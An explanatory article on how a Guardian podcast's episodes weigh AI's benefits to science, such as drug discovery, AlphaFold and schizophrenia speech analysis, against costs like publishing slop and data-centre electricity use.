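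## How do the episodes weigh AI's benefits to science against its costs?

Finlay mostly covers the benefits and the costs in separate episodes. The most optimistic is *Nuclear fusion, new drugs, better batteries*, which came out on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, where ministers discussed the risk of catastrophe. The Guardian offered listeners "some of the huge benefits AI could bring to science". Sample talked about research in general, and Mihaela van der Schaar predicted how AI would change patient care.

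AI does a different job in fusion than in the title's other two examples, drugs and batteries. A fusion reactor has to use magnets to hold gas in place at more than 100 million degrees, and the gas can become unstable within milliseconds. An AI system can train on simulations until it adjusts the magnets faster than any human operator. For drugs and batteries, there are far too many possible chemicals to test, so researchers train a model on compounds with known properties, and it predicts which untested ones are worth making.

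No fusion reactor supplies electricity yet, but there are results for the other two. In June 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI had helped choose the protein that the drug blocks and the drug molecule itself. The trial had 71 patients, all in China. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 among those on a placebo. This is encouraging, but only 18 people took that dose and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so it can't establish that the drug works.

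A University of Chicago team reported in 2025 that it had trained a model on just 58 measurements and used it to search a million possible electrolytes, the substances that carry charge inside a battery. The researchers built batteries from the model's suggestions and gave it the results. After seven rounds, they had four solvents that performed about as well as the best existing ones. The search was impressively quick, but matching existing solvents falls short of the "better batteries" in the title.

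The episode description doesn't include van der Schaar's predictions, but her research suggests what she hopes for. Her group at Cambridge builds models that estimate how an individual patient will respond to a treatment, whereas a clinical trial mainly gives an average across its participants. These estimates are hard to check because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a treatment they didn't receive.

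### Matthew Nour and schizophrenia

Two weeks before the summit, Finlay had interviewed the psychiatrist Matthew Nour for The Guardian's *Could AI help diagnose schizophrenia?* (2023). Psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia mainly by talking to people, since there is no blood test or scan for it. One sign is speech in which each idea connects only loosely to the one before. Nour's team wanted to measure this, because doctors can hear it but can't easily quantify it.

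In *Trajectories through semantic spaces in schizophrenia and the relationship to ripple bursts*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2023) compared 26 people with schizophrenia with 26 people of similar IQ without it. Each person had five minutes to name as many animals as possible, and another five to name words beginning with "p". The researchers used fastText, a language tool from Facebook that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "squid". The team used these numbers to calculate the distance in meaning between each animal and the next. They also worked out the shortest possible route through each person's list and compared it with the order the person had used.

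People tend to name animals in clusters, perhaps pets first and then fish. The patients did this too, but they left a cluster sooner and returned to it more often. The average distance in meaning between consecutive animals was 0.55 for patients and 0.53 for the others, where 0 means no difference. The groups showed no such gap when naming words beginning with "p", a task in which meaning matters much less, so inattention alone is unlikely to explain the result. Half the patients were taking no psychiatric medication, so drugs are not an obvious explanation either.

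The team also recorded participants' brain activity by detecting the weak magnetic fields that neurons produce. Participants whose word choices followed meaning more closely tended to have stronger "ripples", bursts of fast activity that seem to help the brain store the relationships between things.

These are differences between groups, but a doctor has to diagnose one person at a time. On one of the study's measures of how orderly the lists were, the groups differed by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. A rough calculation suggests that a doctor using that measure alone would put about two in three people in the correct group, compared with half by guessing. Diagnosis in a real clinic would be harder, because doctors there usually have to distinguish schizophrenia from other illnesses, and the study's comparison group had no such illness. The University of Oxford announced that the differences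 "indicated the severity of their symptoms", but that claim rests on a moderate correlation (−0.42) among 26 patients, and the correlation was only with symptoms such as difficulty in abstract thinking.

Nour explained to Finlay how doctors might one day use large language models such as ChatGPT. His study had instead used FastText, which gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears. A large language model takes account of the surrounding sentences, so it could in principle analyse an ordinary conversation. In Medical Xpress' *AI language models could help diagnose schizophrenia* (2023), he expected such tools to start reaching clinics "within the next decade", provided that they proved safe and robust. Finlay returned to psychosis and chatbots in 2025, this time to ask whether chatbots were making people ill.

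### The 2024 Nobel prizes

Two Nobel prizes recognised AI research in the same week of October 2024, and Finlay discussed them with three of the Guardian's science staff. The physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for their work in the 1980s on artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells. Hopfield's network stores patterns like valleys in a landscape. Given a damaged picture, it changes one small part at a time, always moving downhill, until it settles on the stored picture that fits best. Hinton used ideas from statistical physics to build a network that could learn the typical features of its examples and generate new examples. Half of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The other half went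 to David Baker, who designs proteins that don't exist in nature. Baker made the first such protein in 2003 with conventional software, and his group now uses AI as well.

The chemistry prize is much stronger evidence than the physics prize that AI benefits science. The physics prize honoured the invention of a technique, and some physicists wondered whether it was physics. The chemistry prize recognised AlphaFold, which solved a problem biologists had struggled with for fifty years. Finding the shape of a single protein in the laboratory could take years, and AlphaFold has now predicted the shapes of nearly all the 200 million proteins known to science. A predicted shape is only an early step towards a drug, but biologists use these predictions every day, and no one can yet claim that AI is as useful in fusion research.

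Hinton and Hassabis had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. AI can be both very useful to science and very dangerous, and neither of them saw a contradiction in that.

### Animal tests and scientific papers

In November 2025, Finlay covered a British government plan to cut animal testing and eventually end it. The Guardian said the cuts would come "through greater use of AI and other technologies". The plan starts with the easier cases, such as tests of whether a chemical irritates the skin or eyes. A model trained on thousands of earlier tests can often predict irritation, especially if the new chemical resembles ones already tested. Laboratory-grown human skin, which isn't AI, can replace much of the remaining testing.

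Tests that depend on the whole body are much harder to replace. The two academics on the episode work on different parts of this problem, although the Guardian's description quotes neither. Hazel Screen, an engineer, develops small devices in which living human cells imitate an organ. Kevin Harrington develops cancer treatments, including viruses that infect tumours and provoke the immune system into attacking them. A dish of cancer cells has no immune system, and a model can't be trained to predict how one will react to a new treatment without data on it. For now, AI seems most useful for deciding which experiments are unnecessary, and researchers will still need animals for some of the others.

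AI also causes problems within science. Eight weeks earlier Finlay had presented *Fraud, AI slop and huge profits: is science publishing broken?*, in which Mark Hanson, of the University of Exeter, proposed solutions. "Slop" is an informal word for poor material mass-produced with AI. A chatbot can write a plausible paper in minutes, while the scientists who review papers are mostly unpaid and need hours for each one. But AI didn't start the growth in papers. Hanson and his colleagues had found that the number published each year rose by about 47% between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Journals that charge authors for each paper already had a reason to publish more.

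### Energy

The July 2024 episode on AI's energy use is the main counterweight to the optimistic episodes. In the episode description, The Guardian contrasted the companies' "lofty ambitions", such as curing diseases and eliminating poverty, with energy demand that was "threatening critical environmental targets". Jillian Ambrose and Alex Hern discussed how big the problem was and whether anyone could solve it in time.

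The description contains no figures, but some alarming ones were circulating that summer. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, had forecast that data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, would use between 650 and 1,050 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. One terawatt-hour would supply about 370,000 British homes for a year. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026*, the increase would roughly equal Sweden's electricity use at the low end of the range, or Germany's at the high end. In the United States, data centres would use about 6% of all electricity.

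The companies' own climate targets were the most obviously at risk. Google aimed to reach net zero by 2030, adding no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removed. Earlier that July it reported that its emissions had risen by 48% since 2019, largely because of data centres and its supply chain. Microsoft had promised to remove more carbon than it emitted by 2030, but its emissions had risen by nearly 30% since 2020. Britain aims to reach net zero by 2050. Researchers at the University of Cambridge later wrote that it was "magical thinking" to suppose that a country could both lead in AI and meet such a target.

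The best current estimate of data centres' electricity use is lower than the 2024 headlines implied. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the growth in their demand that year at 17%, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole. The agency's figure for 2024 was about 415 terawatt-hours, so the total for 2025 was roughly 485, or less than 2% of the world's electricity. The earlier forecast also counted cryptocurrency, but even with a generous allowance for that, demand looks unlikely to reach the top of the forecast's range for 2026. The 485 terawatt-hours also cover video, email and everything else data centres do, so AI's share is smaller, but it is growing fast. The IEA expects data centres to use twice as much electricity by 2030, and those that focus on AI to use three times as much.

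Efficiency gains alone aren't curbing AI's electricity use. The electricity needed for each AI task is falling at a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in the history of energy, but more people are using AI, and for more energy-intensive work such as running agents. Companies are also buying cleaner power. Technology firms signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025. They also have conditional agreements to buy 45 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024, though these agreements don't guarantee that the reactors will be built. Developers who can't wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired power plants, mostly in the United States, which would add to emissions.

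The IEA is fairly hopeful about AI's energy use. Its director, Fatih Birol, calls AI "an energy maker" because it is driving investment in new kinds of power. The Cambridge researchers are less hopeful and point out that forecasts of the industry's demand depend on technology firms' own claims. Both could be right, since a source of less than 2% of electricity demand is manageable globally but can still be a serious problem for one country's grid.

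It is also misleading to weigh all of this electricity against the benefits to science, because a model that ranks battery chemicals uses far less power than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A government could support such models while worrying about chatbots, although the distinction is weakening as scientists start to use the same large models as everyone else.

Finlay returned to the subject on 27 August 2026 in The Guardian's *Everyone hates datacentres. Do we really need them?*, which brings her known AI episodes to eighteen. She and her guest, Aisha Down, discussed whether communities could resist the "loud, unsightly" buildings that the government wanted more of. In 2024 the worry had been about climate targets. Cleaner electricity would go a long way towards meeting those targets, but it would not reduce the noise.
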